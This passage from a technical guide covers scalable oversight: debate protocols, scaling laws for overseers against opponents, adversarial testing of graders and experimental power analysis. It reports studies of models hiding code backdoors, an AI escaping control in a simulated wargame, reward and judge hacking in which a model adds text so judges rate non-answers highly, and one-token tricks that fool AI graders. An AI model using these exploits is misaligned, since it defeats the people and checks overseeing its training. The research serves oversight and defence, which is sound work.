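A deeper split improves accuracy only if each part's error rate falls faster than the number of parts grows. Three parts that are each wrong 10% of the time give a correct whole 73% of the time. With 81 parts, each part's error rate has to fall to about 0.4% to match that, and lower still if the combining steps can fail. Splitting should therefore stop as soon as a person can check each part in the time available. If the answer to one part would change the question in another, the two should stay together.

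The developer should also run the task unsplit on examples with known answers and compare the results. In Kim and colleagues' data, adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. That figure is not a fixed limit, because their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results and the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

People's time is best spent checking the leaves where independent attempts disagree. With two attempts at each of 81 leaves, the attempts would differ on fewer than two leaves on average. If a person settled those correctly, the chance that the whole answer is correct would rise from 44% to about 99%. If half of the errors were shared, the chance would rise only to 66%, because the person would never look at the leaves where both attempts made the same error. People should therefore also check some randomly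 chosen leaves on which the attempts agree. These checks will rarely correct a particular answer, but over many tasks they show how common shared errors are. Using different models or differently worded prompts may make shared errors rarer.

The steps that combine the parts deserve a disproportionate share of the checkers' attention, because a single error there can make the answer wrong even when the parts are correct. Parts that could overturn the conclusion by themselves deserve attention next.

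### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

One claim in Ought's experiment was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading. Judges accepted the argument. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, which none of the subclaims contradicted. The experts arguing against the claim could only quote the review, so they couldn't point out this gap in the argument. Under one setting, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing.

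Showing the subclaims to someone who hadn't seen the claim and asking what followed from them might have helped, since that person would have had no reason to mention a political statement. Checking the parts more carefully wouldn't have helped. Critics should also be free to say in their own words what is missing.

Another test is to split the same task differently. Wu and colleagues found that moving the boundaries between passages considerably changed the summary of a book. If two sensible splits lead to different conclusions, at least one conclusion depends on how the task was split. The person who combines the parts should also be able to open the original sources. Wu and colleagues thought such access might have reduced the build-up of errors in their summaries.

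Even with these tests, developers need experts to check finished answers regularly against the sources, without using the tree. If the parts keep passing while the experts' scores for whole answers fall, or if the pass rates and scores were never close, the split is causing checkers to miss errors and the developer should use fewer, larger parts.

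## Using the protocols to evaluate models and their overseers

Experimenters can also use these protocols to test models and their overseers on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. If a judge sides with a debater, the debater's answer may be right, the debater may be more skilled than the opponent, or the judge may be easy to fool. A single result can't distinguish these explanations, so an evaluation has to vary one factor and hold the rest fixed.

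| To measure | Vary | Hold fixed | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quality of an answer | the answers | debaters and judge | how often the better answer wins, whoever defends it |
| The strength of a debater | the debaters | questions and judge | wins when each debater argues both sides |
| The strength of a critic | the critics | solutions and grader | real errors found |
| The reliability of a judge | the judges | transcripts | verdicts that match the ground truth |

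### Rating overseers against their opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They had up to 14 language models play both roles in four games:

- Mafia: five villagers, the overseers, try to work out through discussion and voting which player is secretly the Mafia.
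- Debate: a judge, the overseer, reads three rounds of argument between two models and picks an answer.
- Backdoor Code: the opponent hides a flaw in a program, which must still pass its original tests but fail on an input the opponent has chosen. The overseer inspects the code.
- Wargames: an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

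Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the opponent is rated *d* points above the overseer, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With *d* = 100, the power of ten is 10^0.25, or about 1.78, so the overseer wins 1/2.78 of the time, or 36%. With *d* = 400, it wins about 9% of the time.

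Engels and colleagues related models' skill in a game to their general capability, which they measured by rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They model the relation as a sloping line with a flat stretch at each end, because models below some level of ability can't play the game at all and models above some higher level already play it perfectly. They first tried this on a game in which players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. A player who can leave a multiple of five will win by continuing to do so. Once models had discovered this strategy, greater general ability made no difference to their play.

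The slopes differed a lot between the four oversight games. In Mafia, both ratings rose with general ability, but the overseers' rose faster. In Debate and Wargames, the overseers' ratings rose while the opponents' stayed roughly level. In Backdoor Code, the opponents' ratings rose faster. Stronger opponents won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. The opponent's rating in this game therefore reflects coding skill at least as much as skill at deception.

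Engels and colleagues then estimated how large a capability gap a chain of overseers could cover. Each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The chain works only if every overseer wins, so the win probabilities multiply. Suppose both ratings rise one for one with general ability, and the overseer has a 300-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Against an opponent 400 general points stronger, the overseer is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both win 41% of the time. Dividing the gap into three equal steps instead lowers the figure to 38%.

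"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates success rates of 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate, given a general Elo gap of 400 points and the best number of links. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate appears much safer than the others mainly because its judge chooses between two answers and could be right half the time by guessing.

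These estimates go well beyond the data. The models' Arena ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair was 400 points apart. The fitted lines can give a rough prediction for a new model inside that range, but they can't show where either side will stop improving, and the estimates assume that neither does. If an overseer stopped improving while its opponent kept gaining one game point for each general point, every further 100 points would divide the overseer's odds by about 1.8. Arena (2026), as the site is now called, rated its top model at 1,527 on 22 November, which is 150 points above the strongest model in the study, although ratings from different years are only roughly comparable.

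The researchers also prompted the opponents to be deceptive rather than training them for it, so a model that had practised evading overseers might do considerably better. A developer could still repeat the games with each new generation of models. If opponents' ratings start rising faster than overseers', oversight is getting harder, whether or not that trend continues.

### Does the protocol reward honesty?

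Someone who plans to train a model on a judge's verdicts also needs to know whether the model would be rewarded more for telling the truth than for lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy doesn't measure this.

A judge who accepts every answer a model gives will be right as often as the model is, which was over 90% of the time in a trial of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on grade-school math problems. But that judge would also accept every answer from a model that always lied.

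Their measure, the agent score difference, compares two runs on the same question. In one, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge then gives that answer probability *p*. In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge then gives that answer probability *q*. The score is log *p* − log *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0.

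The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because the judge reads different arguments in the two runs. They do add up to 1 when identical debaters make their statements simultaneously, since the judge then reads the same transcript in both runs, and the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge's own answers. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities, the same comparison gives Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted.

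The researchers tested four protocols on 100 math problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the models arguing before the judge had a calculator, but the judge did not. The published scores use squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values, and the formula simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*), which runs from −2 to 2. The four versions of debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and 1.23 for a judge that read a single one-sided argument. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37. The researchers suggest that questioning the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

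Debate's lead over no help is smaller than it may look. The scores for the judge alone and for simultaneous debate can be converted back into the average probability the judge gave the right answer, which was about 81% without help and 85% after a debate. More persuasive debaters were associated with higher scores, which is encouraging, but the comparison used only five versions of the arguing model and one judge.

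Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their test depends on models imitating honest and dishonest behaviour when told to. They also acknowledge that an average can hide the rare case that matters most, so they suggest also looking at a protocol's worst scores. Accuracy is still the right measure for a team that only wants to label this month's outputs correctly, because the team cares about the answers its model actually gives. The score difference is more useful for deciding whether to use the verdicts as a reward.

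### Grading the objection as well as the verdict

Like a proof verifier, a critic can be right to reject a solution even when its reason is mistaken. A dataset that marks the errors lets researchers check whether the critic rejected a solution because of the real flaw. It also makes it much harder to score well by luck. If half the solutions in a test are wrong, guessing gets half the verdicts right, but guessing which of ten steps is faulty works only one time in ten.

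*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five such datasets. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth includes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Most contain long solutions that experts have either approved or annotated with the errors they found. The models first had to say whether a solution was correct and then, if it was flawed, identify the error. A Claude model decided whether a model's description of an error matched the expert's. The table gives the best score any tested model achieved on the solution-level tasks that included error grading.

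| Material | Verdict (F1) | Error identified (%) | For comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80.4 | 34.4, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69.1 | 78.5, a model shown the correct solution too |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87.4 | 90.5, a model shown the correct solution too |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 76.8 | 59.6, human experts |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | – | 40.1 | 26.4, human experts |

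Some models did noticeably worse when they had to name the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it identified fewer of the errors. A developer who looked only at verdicts might have picked any of the three as a critic.

The task in the last row is the hardest and the closest to what a judge faces in a debate, where a debater may argue badly for a true conclusion. Both models and people tended to miss flaws in an argument whose conclusion was right. The experts' low score also suggests that they often disagreed about the main flaw, so some of the "wrong" answers were probably defensible.

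The science row has a similar problem. Even when o3 had the correct solution next to the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time. A critic that scored 69.1% may therefore be much closer to the practical limit than it appears.

### Ranking models by debate

Several benchmarks rank models by how well they argue. This is attractive because a debate has no fixed maximum score, whereas an ordinary test stops being informative once most models answer nearly everything correctly.

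*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) turns 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge exam, into debates. One model defends the official answer. The other is told that it is wrong and proposes an alternative. A judge who doesn't know the answer declares a winner or asks for another round. If there is no winner after five rounds, the defender wins. Each pair of the eleven models debated every question twice, switching roles, for a total of 5,500 debates.

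The ranking was close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy, with most models moving only one or two places. Memorising the test also gave no visible advantage in debate. After Cao and Zhao trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions, its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original. With about 100 debates, 46% can't be distinguished from the 50% expected of an equal opponent, so the result doesn't show that memorising made the model worse at debating.

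*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes putting models one at a time in front of the same eight critics. It warns that an adversarial format doesn't by itself create enough pressure to measure a model accurately. Polite or inattentive critics would make every model look robust.

Other tests rank the judges. Researchers have compared language models' ratings with human ones on a collection of more than 600 debate speeches, each rated by many people. *DebateFlow*, by the developer shippy, asks models to read a four-turn debate, predict the winner and score each side. Agreement with human raters helps show whether a model can stand in for an audience, but it doesn't establish that either would side with the truth.

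### When the better debater is wrong

The easiest mistake with all these benchmarks is to treat persuasiveness as correctness. In Cao and Zhao's tournament, Mistral 7B, the weakest model, won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 even when it had the correct answer. They present this as evidence that the method identifies the more capable model, which is fair, but anyone who took the winner's answer as correct would have been wrong in 90% of those debates.

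In their debates between DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek won 88% of the time when it held the official answer and 78% when it argued against that answer, so holding the official answer raised its win rate by only ten percentage points. Across both sets of debates, the official answer won 55% of the time, barely better than chance, even though the same debates clearly separated the two models.

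Cao and Zhao acknowledge the risk but expect it to shrink on difficult questions, where rhetoric without substance should fail. That seems optimistic, because the judge is also less able to recognise substance on difficult questions. The close match between debate wins and exam accuracy doesn't rule out the risk either, because models that know more usually argue better. The two rankings can agree across eleven models even if the judge often picks the wrong answer to individual questions.

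Instructions to the judge can mix correctness with persuasiveness. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), the judge had to weigh factuality together with clarity, conciseness, persuasiveness and other criteria, then name a single winner. The paper argues that the game is fair however weak the judge is, because both debaters face the same judge. It may well be fair to the debaters, but the verdict still can't show whether the winner was right.

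Letting several judges debate can have a similar effect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a system whose verdicts became less robust when AI judges debated them. It suggests, among other explanations, that the more forceful judges may have persuaded the more accurate ones, and that the judges may have organised the discussion around an early argument.

### Building an evaluation

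1. Choose what to measure, using the first table, and decide what to hold fixed.
2. Collect questions with known answers, and mark the errors in wrong solutions where possible. Have a second expert check the labels and remove ambiguous items. Recchia and colleagues' annotators marked only 222 of 319 medical items as reliable.
3. Test the judge alone and the strongest available model. If either is nearly perfect, find harder questions or use a weaker judge.
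4. Include questions on which both debaters are wrong, and let the judge reject both answers. In earlier experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate made errors harder to catch in exactly these cases.
5. Have every debater argue both sides of every question, and show each debate to the judge in both speaking orders.
6. Use several judges, from one that can barely follow the arguments to one nearly as capable as the debaters. Record each judge's answer before it reads anything.
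7. Report accuracy separately for debates in which the stronger debater was right and those in which it was wrong.

The third step needs repeating as models improve. On the plain version of the Python task in *FindTheFlaws*, the best model's verdicts scored 0.98, the same as the experts', so this task can no longer separate the leading models. It may still work for testing oversight with a weaker model as the judge, as in sandwiching experiments, because that test depends on the gap between the judge's verdicts and the answer key.

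Speaking order can easily produce a false result. Suppose a judge picks whoever speaks second 60% of the time, regardless of content. If the correct debater always speaks second, the judge scores 60% without having understood anything. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the correct debater went first. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both debaters wrote each statement simultaneously, and the researchers presented every debate in both orders, which turned 100 questions into 200 debates. Running both orders cancels the bias in the average score. Counting how often a judge's verdict changes when only the order does also shows how unreliable the judge is, even on questions without a known answer.

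Using several judges also helps reveal when one is faulty. Cao and Zhao repeated a smaller tournament of four models with seven judges, and six of them produced the same ranking. The seventh, Mistral 7B, gave the four debaters 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins. It had mostly failed to write its verdicts in the required format, so the software awarded those debates to the defender by default. With only that judge, the four models would have looked equally strong. The agreement among the other six makes the ranking more credible, but all six could still be persuaded by the same well-argued falsehood.

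The last step would show whether judges are mostly following the stronger debater. They are if, for example, they are right 90% of the time when that debater has the correct answer but only 30% of the time when it doesn't. The unweighted average of 60% would hide this, and so would the judges' overall accuracy, which would be 78% if the stronger debater were right on 80% of the questions.

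## Using adversarial roles to find errors in graders and models

An evaluation can reveal only the errors that its questions happen to provoke. A model that plays a dishonest debater, a critic or a sneaky prover searches for errors, because its reward depends on finding them. A developer can use that search without trusting the protocol it came from, because one confirmed false answer that a grader accepted shows that the grader isn't sound, even if the model that found it played badly and missed a hundred others. It also gives the developer something to fix. (A grader here is anything that supplies the score, such as an AI judge, a reward model or a program that runs tests.)

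### Testing a grader

The test needs tasks with ground truth, so that nobody has to rely on the grader to know which answers are wrong.

1. Set some of the tasks aside for step 6.
2. Prompt a model to write wrong answers that the grader will accept. If prompting finds little, train the model, rewarding it for wrong answers that score well. This is the sneaky prover's role, played against a fixed grader.
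3. Collect the wrong answers that the grader accepts, and have a person confirm a sample. Some will turn out to be right, because answer keys contain mistakes.
4. Sort the errors into kinds. The grader may have accepted an answer with almost no content, a polished argument with a false step, text aimed at the grader itself, or work that slips through a gap in the tests.
5. Correct the grader by retraining it on examples, rewording its instructions or handing part of the check to a program.
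6. Retest it on errors that played no part in the correction, including at least one whole kind, and on correct answers. Then repeat step 2 from the start against the corrected grader.

Sorting errors matters because some do far more damage than others. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that an error's structure matters more than its frequency. In one of those studies, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of its questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, though another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In a different study, the experimenters planted a flaw that the model could trigger at will, and the model's final accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A rare error that a model can reproduce therefore deserves attention before a common one that occurs at random.

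*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) ran a similar loop without ground truth. It trained an adversary to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. People then checked pairs in which the adversary's answer had outscored another answer. Across three leading reward models, they judged the adversary's answer worse in 79% to 100% of these pairs. Training a model against the same reward models for too long produced such pairs only 18% to 24% of the time. Attacks on one reward model mostly failed on the others.

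The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to a reward model's training data, retrained it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded. Models trained on the corrected grader stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. The improvement barely showed on a standard benchmark, where the corrected grader scored 84.0 and an ordinary one 83.3. The procedure took about three times the usual computing time. It can miss any error that both reward models make, which is a good reason to use ground truth where it exists.

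An AI judge is a poor substitute for the person in step 3. For one of the reward models, people confirmed 83% of the adversary's successes, while a large Llama model confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that AI judges sometimes misjudge the same answers as the reward model.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of the retest. One of the team's training runs had collapsed into very short answers without reasoning, which the AI grader accepted. The team tried ten nearly empty answers on a range of graders, and GPT-4o accepted one of them up to 35% of the time. They then took 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test answers appeared in the new data, yet the retrained graders almost never accepted them.

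Zhao and colleagues also checked that the new graders still agreed with people on ordinary answers. This check matters because a grader can pass a retest simply by rejecting more of everything. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps in a coding benchmark, and 62% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Zhao and colleagues retested only one kind of error, so their results don't show whether the correction would help against a long, detailed answer that is wrong. Step 6 therefore leaves a whole kind of error out of the correction.

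### A model that misled judges it had never met

If the developer doesn't search for a grader's errors, the model in training may learn to exploit them, as happened with judge hacking in debate training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this exploitation can be to recognise. The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored answers to open-ended requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to reproduce its scores. The researchers then trained three small models against those judges and had the gold standard score their answers.

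Models showed ordinary reward hacking when their judges scored answers without reasoning first. Their scores from the training judge approached the maximum while their gold-standard scores fell, and a larger judge only delayed this. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard scores kept rising, but a model based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to avoid the task and add text that led the judge to rate the non-answer highly. It did so consistently in the roughly 100 examples the researchers inspected.

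The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, the model scored 89.6%, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and more than four points ahead of Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. But another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Models trained from Qwen did worse. The researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times, even adding rules against this trick, but the gold standard still failed to detect it.

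A developer without ground truth might well have checked for reward hacking with a stronger judge kept out of training, but here that judge would have approved. This may be partly because the small judges had learned from the gold standard's reasoning and so shared its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues left out that training, the gold-standard scores fell in the usual way. But that training can't explain why GPT-4.1 was misled too. Adding more judges may not help much either, since Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes.

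On a fixed set of answers, a judge with a marking scheme but no reasoning scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect, and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. These similar scores did not predict the quite different results of training against each judge. A person exposed the trick by reading the answers, which any developer can do for a few dozen of them.

### Letting a validator confirm each error

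In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), an external validator confirms or rejects each failure the critic proposes, so the critic doesn't have to persuade a judge. For biographies, the validator first checks that the disputed statement appears in the sentence the critic named, so the critic can't earn reward by inventing a false claim. For programs, the validator runs the model's program and a reference program on the critic's input and compares the outputs.

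| Task | Before training (%) | Trained with every check (%) | Trained with the critic (%) | Checks, every / critic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sentence biographies, facts correct | 69.6 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 169 / 38 |
| Medical text, facts correct | 90.9 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 524 / 77 |
| Programming, average of benchmarks | 50.8 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 7,860 / 192 |

The critic's advantage in accuracy is about one point in each row, so its main benefit is needing fewer checks. In programming, much of that saving comes from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. The reference programs are a weak point because a language model wrote them. If a reference contains the same bug as the program under test, the outputs match and the validator misses the bug. This weakness probably didn't affect the results much, because a second coding model's average score was almost the same with references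 from GPT-4o (56.5%) as with references from a Qwen model (56.6%).

Training made the critic's objections more specific. Given a biography of the theologian Amina Wadud, the untrained critic wrongly denied that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States, while the trained critic noticed that a prayer she had led took place in a church hall, not a mosque. Given a drawing program, the untrained critic tested whether an empty canvas could be resized. The trained critic tried resizing a canvas with a picture on it and found that the program erased the picture.

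### Debates that provoke unsafe answers

Debate can also expose unsafe behaviour that a single question wouldn't. In *RedDebate* (2025), Asad, Obadinma and colleagues had three small models answer harmful requests over three rounds, reading each other's answers before responding again. LlamaGuard, an AI safety classifier, labelled every answer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, 38.7% of answers were unsafe when the models answered once on their own. This fell to 28.8% in a plain debate and 21.0% when another model asked probing questions.

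The useful cases for red-teaming are those in which a model answered cautiously at first but unsafely later, as it responded to the other participants. A single-turn test would have recorded these models as safe. These failures happened most often when one extra model attacked each answer and another defended it. The probing questions caused fewer of them but exposed them sooner.

Stopping the debate as soon as every answer in a round was safe cut the number of responses by nearly half, but it also missed some failures that appeared in later rounds. The models kept a store of lessons from earlier mistakes, and when the researchers rebuilt it without these failures, unsafe answers rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. Letting the debate run to the end is therefore better for finding failures.

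The classifier's errors limit what these figures show. Asad and colleagues compared it with human labels on 315 answers and found 87% accuracy, 90% precision and 94% recall. Those results are consistent with a sample in which about four in five answers were safe. If so, the classifier passed at least a quarter of the unsafe ones. In a test with larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers fell from 9.0% to 1.3% over three rounds, but a classifier with this error rate can't establish a rate that low. People should read the answers it flags and a random sample of those it passes.

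Other systems use debate to grade answers instead of provoking them. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a critic argues that a response is unsafe, a defender offers more innocent readings, and a judge assigns a risk score. *RADAR* (2025) has one model apply explicit safety rules, another look for hidden violations, and a third challenge them both. These systems are also graders, so a developer can test them with the six steps above.

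### When the search finds nothing

A clean result means only that this adversary, with this prompt and budget, found no error. People can easily read more into it, partly because random testing does support a stronger conclusion.

Suppose a grader judges 300 answers drawn independently at random and makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of it making no mistakes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. More generally, the rule of three puts this bound at about 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* independent random trials.

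The bound applies only to answers from the same source as the sample. Suppose the grader accepts any answer with some odd feature, and one ordinary answer in 100,000 has it. A random sample of 300 will miss the flaw 99.7% of the time, and the 1% bound will still be true. But a training run that samples a million answers will include about ten with the feature. Each time, the reward makes the feature more likely, until nearly every answer has it. The bound then no longer applies, because the model has stopped writing the kind of answer that the developer sampled.

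Three hundred failed attacks don't establish a 1% upper bound on the grader's error rate, because the attacks aren't independent random trials. They all depend on the tendencies of one model, and an adaptive adversary changes its approach after each failure. If the developer freezes the adversary and draws the tasks at random, the bound applies to that adversary's success rate on the pool the tasks came from. A different adversary, or the same one after more training, might succeed every time.

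Whether a search finds a flaw depends on how long it runs and on chance. In the experiment with reasoning judges, gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, so a search that stopped at 600 steps might have missed the trick. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which training collapsed in five of ten runs because the model had found a flaw in its judge. At that rate, a single run would miss the flaw half the time, but five independent runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time.

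A search can also find few errors because the model has learned to evade it. When the critic in *RLAC* stayed frozen, the validator eventually rejected about 81% of its objections, even though the biographies still contained an average of 3.8 false statements out of 21.5. Picking a statement at random would have found a false one about 18% of the time, almost as often as the critic did.

The result of an adversarial search also goes out of date. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the models writing them grew stronger. A developer should therefore record the adversary, its prompt, its budget and the number of runs, and repeat the search whenever a stronger model becomes available.

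## Designing experiments so that a negative result is informative

An experiment that finds no benefit from a protocol can be uninformative, just as an adversary's failure to find a flaw in a grader proves little about the grader. Suppose a team gives 100 people one question each and shows 50 of them a debate as well. The group with the debate gives 36 right answers, and the other group gives 35. Debate may be useless for such questions, the debaters may have argued badly, or the judges may have been unable to follow them. The questions may also have been too easy for help to matter, the answer key may contain mistakes, or 50 people per group may be too few to show a real gain. The team can't tell which of these explains the result, so it doesn't know what to fix.

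Some of these problems hide only part of a benefit. If 10% of the answers in a key to two-choice questions are wrong, a true gain of ten points shows up as eight, because judges lose credit whenever they correctly disagree with the key. The team then needs about 50% more judgments to detect the gain.

### What to decide beforehand

1. Name the assumption under test. "Debate works" is too broad. "A reply from the other side helps judges who can't see the source text" is specific enough to turn out false.
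2. Show that there is room to improve. The judge alone should score well below what it would score with ideal help.
3. Include a condition known to help, such as an expert's note that points to the error. If judges don't improve even with that, the experiment probably can't detect help from any source.
4. Set a minimum level of ability for the debaters and the judges, and test both before the main experiment.
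5. Vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.
6. Choose the smallest gain that would matter, and fix the sample size and the analysis to match.
7. Write down what each possible result would change.

Naming the assumption also shows what the experiment has to hold constant. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a one-turn version of its experiment in which neither debater could reply. The judge therefore saw the same format in debate and in double consultancy, with one speech for each answer. Judges were equally accurate in both at the start of training, but were later more accurate in debate. Since the formats were identical, the likely cause is that the two sets of models had trained for different rewards.

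An experiment can give a negative result just because the judge had little room to improve. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues tried an extra debate turn with both their ordinary judge, whose performance was already holding up, and a weakened one. The extra turn would have looked useless if they had tried it only with the ordinary judge.

Researchers might require debaters to find the flaw in at least 70% of wrong answers when nobody is arguing with them, and judges to pick the right side when the other side's argument is absurd. Several judges of different strength are better than one, because a single pairing of debater and judge can easily fall outside the range where debate can help the judge. Elasky and colleagues' critics, for example, helped only judges who were worse than the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones.

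Fixing the analysis in advance stops a team from trying ten measures and reporting the one that supports its view, which is especially tempting when AI agents can run a new variation overnight. For *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), agents wrote the specification for each stage from the author's design, and the author reviewed it. Before starting the runs, they locked it with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash shows that nobody changed the design after seeing the results, though it can't improve a bad design. The agents also checked 300 answers to see whether the software was reading them correctly.

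### How many judgments

Let p₁ be the judges' accuracy without help and p₂ their accuracy with it. If separate groups work with and without help, the number of judgments needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which will show a difference one time in 20 when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real.

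Reliably detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250, judgments per group, while a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 290. A team that plans for a ten-point rise and collects 290 judgments per group has only about a 27% chance of detecting a five-point one. With 50 people in each group, the team in the opening example could reliably have detected a rise from 70% only if it reached at least about 91%.

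These figures assume that the judgments are independent. If each person judges *m* questions and the correlation between one person's results is *r*, the sample must be 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large. With 20 questions per person and a correlation of only 0.05, a sample of 1,250 becomes about 2,440. Several judgments of the same question create a similar problem, so adding questions usually helps more than adding judges to existing questions.

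Testing the same judges before and after they get help can save a lot of work. Suppose that 10% of verdicts change from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. About 470 pairs of judgments are enough to detect that net gain of five points. The team still needs some judges who look again without help, as a control.

### From "no difference found" to "no difference larger than this"

A result that isn't statistically significant means that the data are compatible with a difference of zero. They are usually compatible with many other differences as well. An equivalence test checks whether the data exclude every difference large enough to matter. The team first chooses a margin, say five points, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, the team can report that any difference is smaller than five points.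 (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

Suppose that judges are right 70.0% of the time without a debate and 70.5% with one. With 1,250 judgments per group, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +3.5 percentage points, so the team can rule out a five-point gain. With 290 per group, it runs from about −6 to +7. The difference isn't significant in either experiment, but only the larger one is precise enough to show that it is small. To have an 80% chance of showing this when the two conditions really are equal, the team needs about 1,440 judgments per group.

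A small difference between two groups is weak evidence that they are equal if the confidence interval is wide. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who answered the question that had been debated were right 57.6% of the time, and people who answered a different question on the same topic were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers took the small difference as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points. At the upper end, people who answered a different question would be right only about 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and no benefit would have carried over.

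The researchers' power analysis called for at least 200 participants, and they recruited 507. But they planned for a conventional "medium" effect rather than a particular gain in accuracy. With about 90 people in each group, they could reliably detect a difference between two protocols only if it was at least around 20 points. Most developers would adopt a protocol for a much smaller gain.

Together, the interval and the condition known to help determine what a team can conclude:

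| Condition known to help | Interval for the protocol's gain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No clear gain | Any | Repair the experiment, starting with the judges, questions and labels |
| Clear gain | Entirely below the smallest useful gain | Drop the protocol for this use, or change it |
| Clear gain | Partly above and partly below | Collect more data, or accept that the question is still open |
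| Clear gain | Entirely above | Use it, and test it with a different gap between judge and debater |

If a team would do the same thing in every row, it doesn't need the experiment.

### How a series of null results led to hidden information

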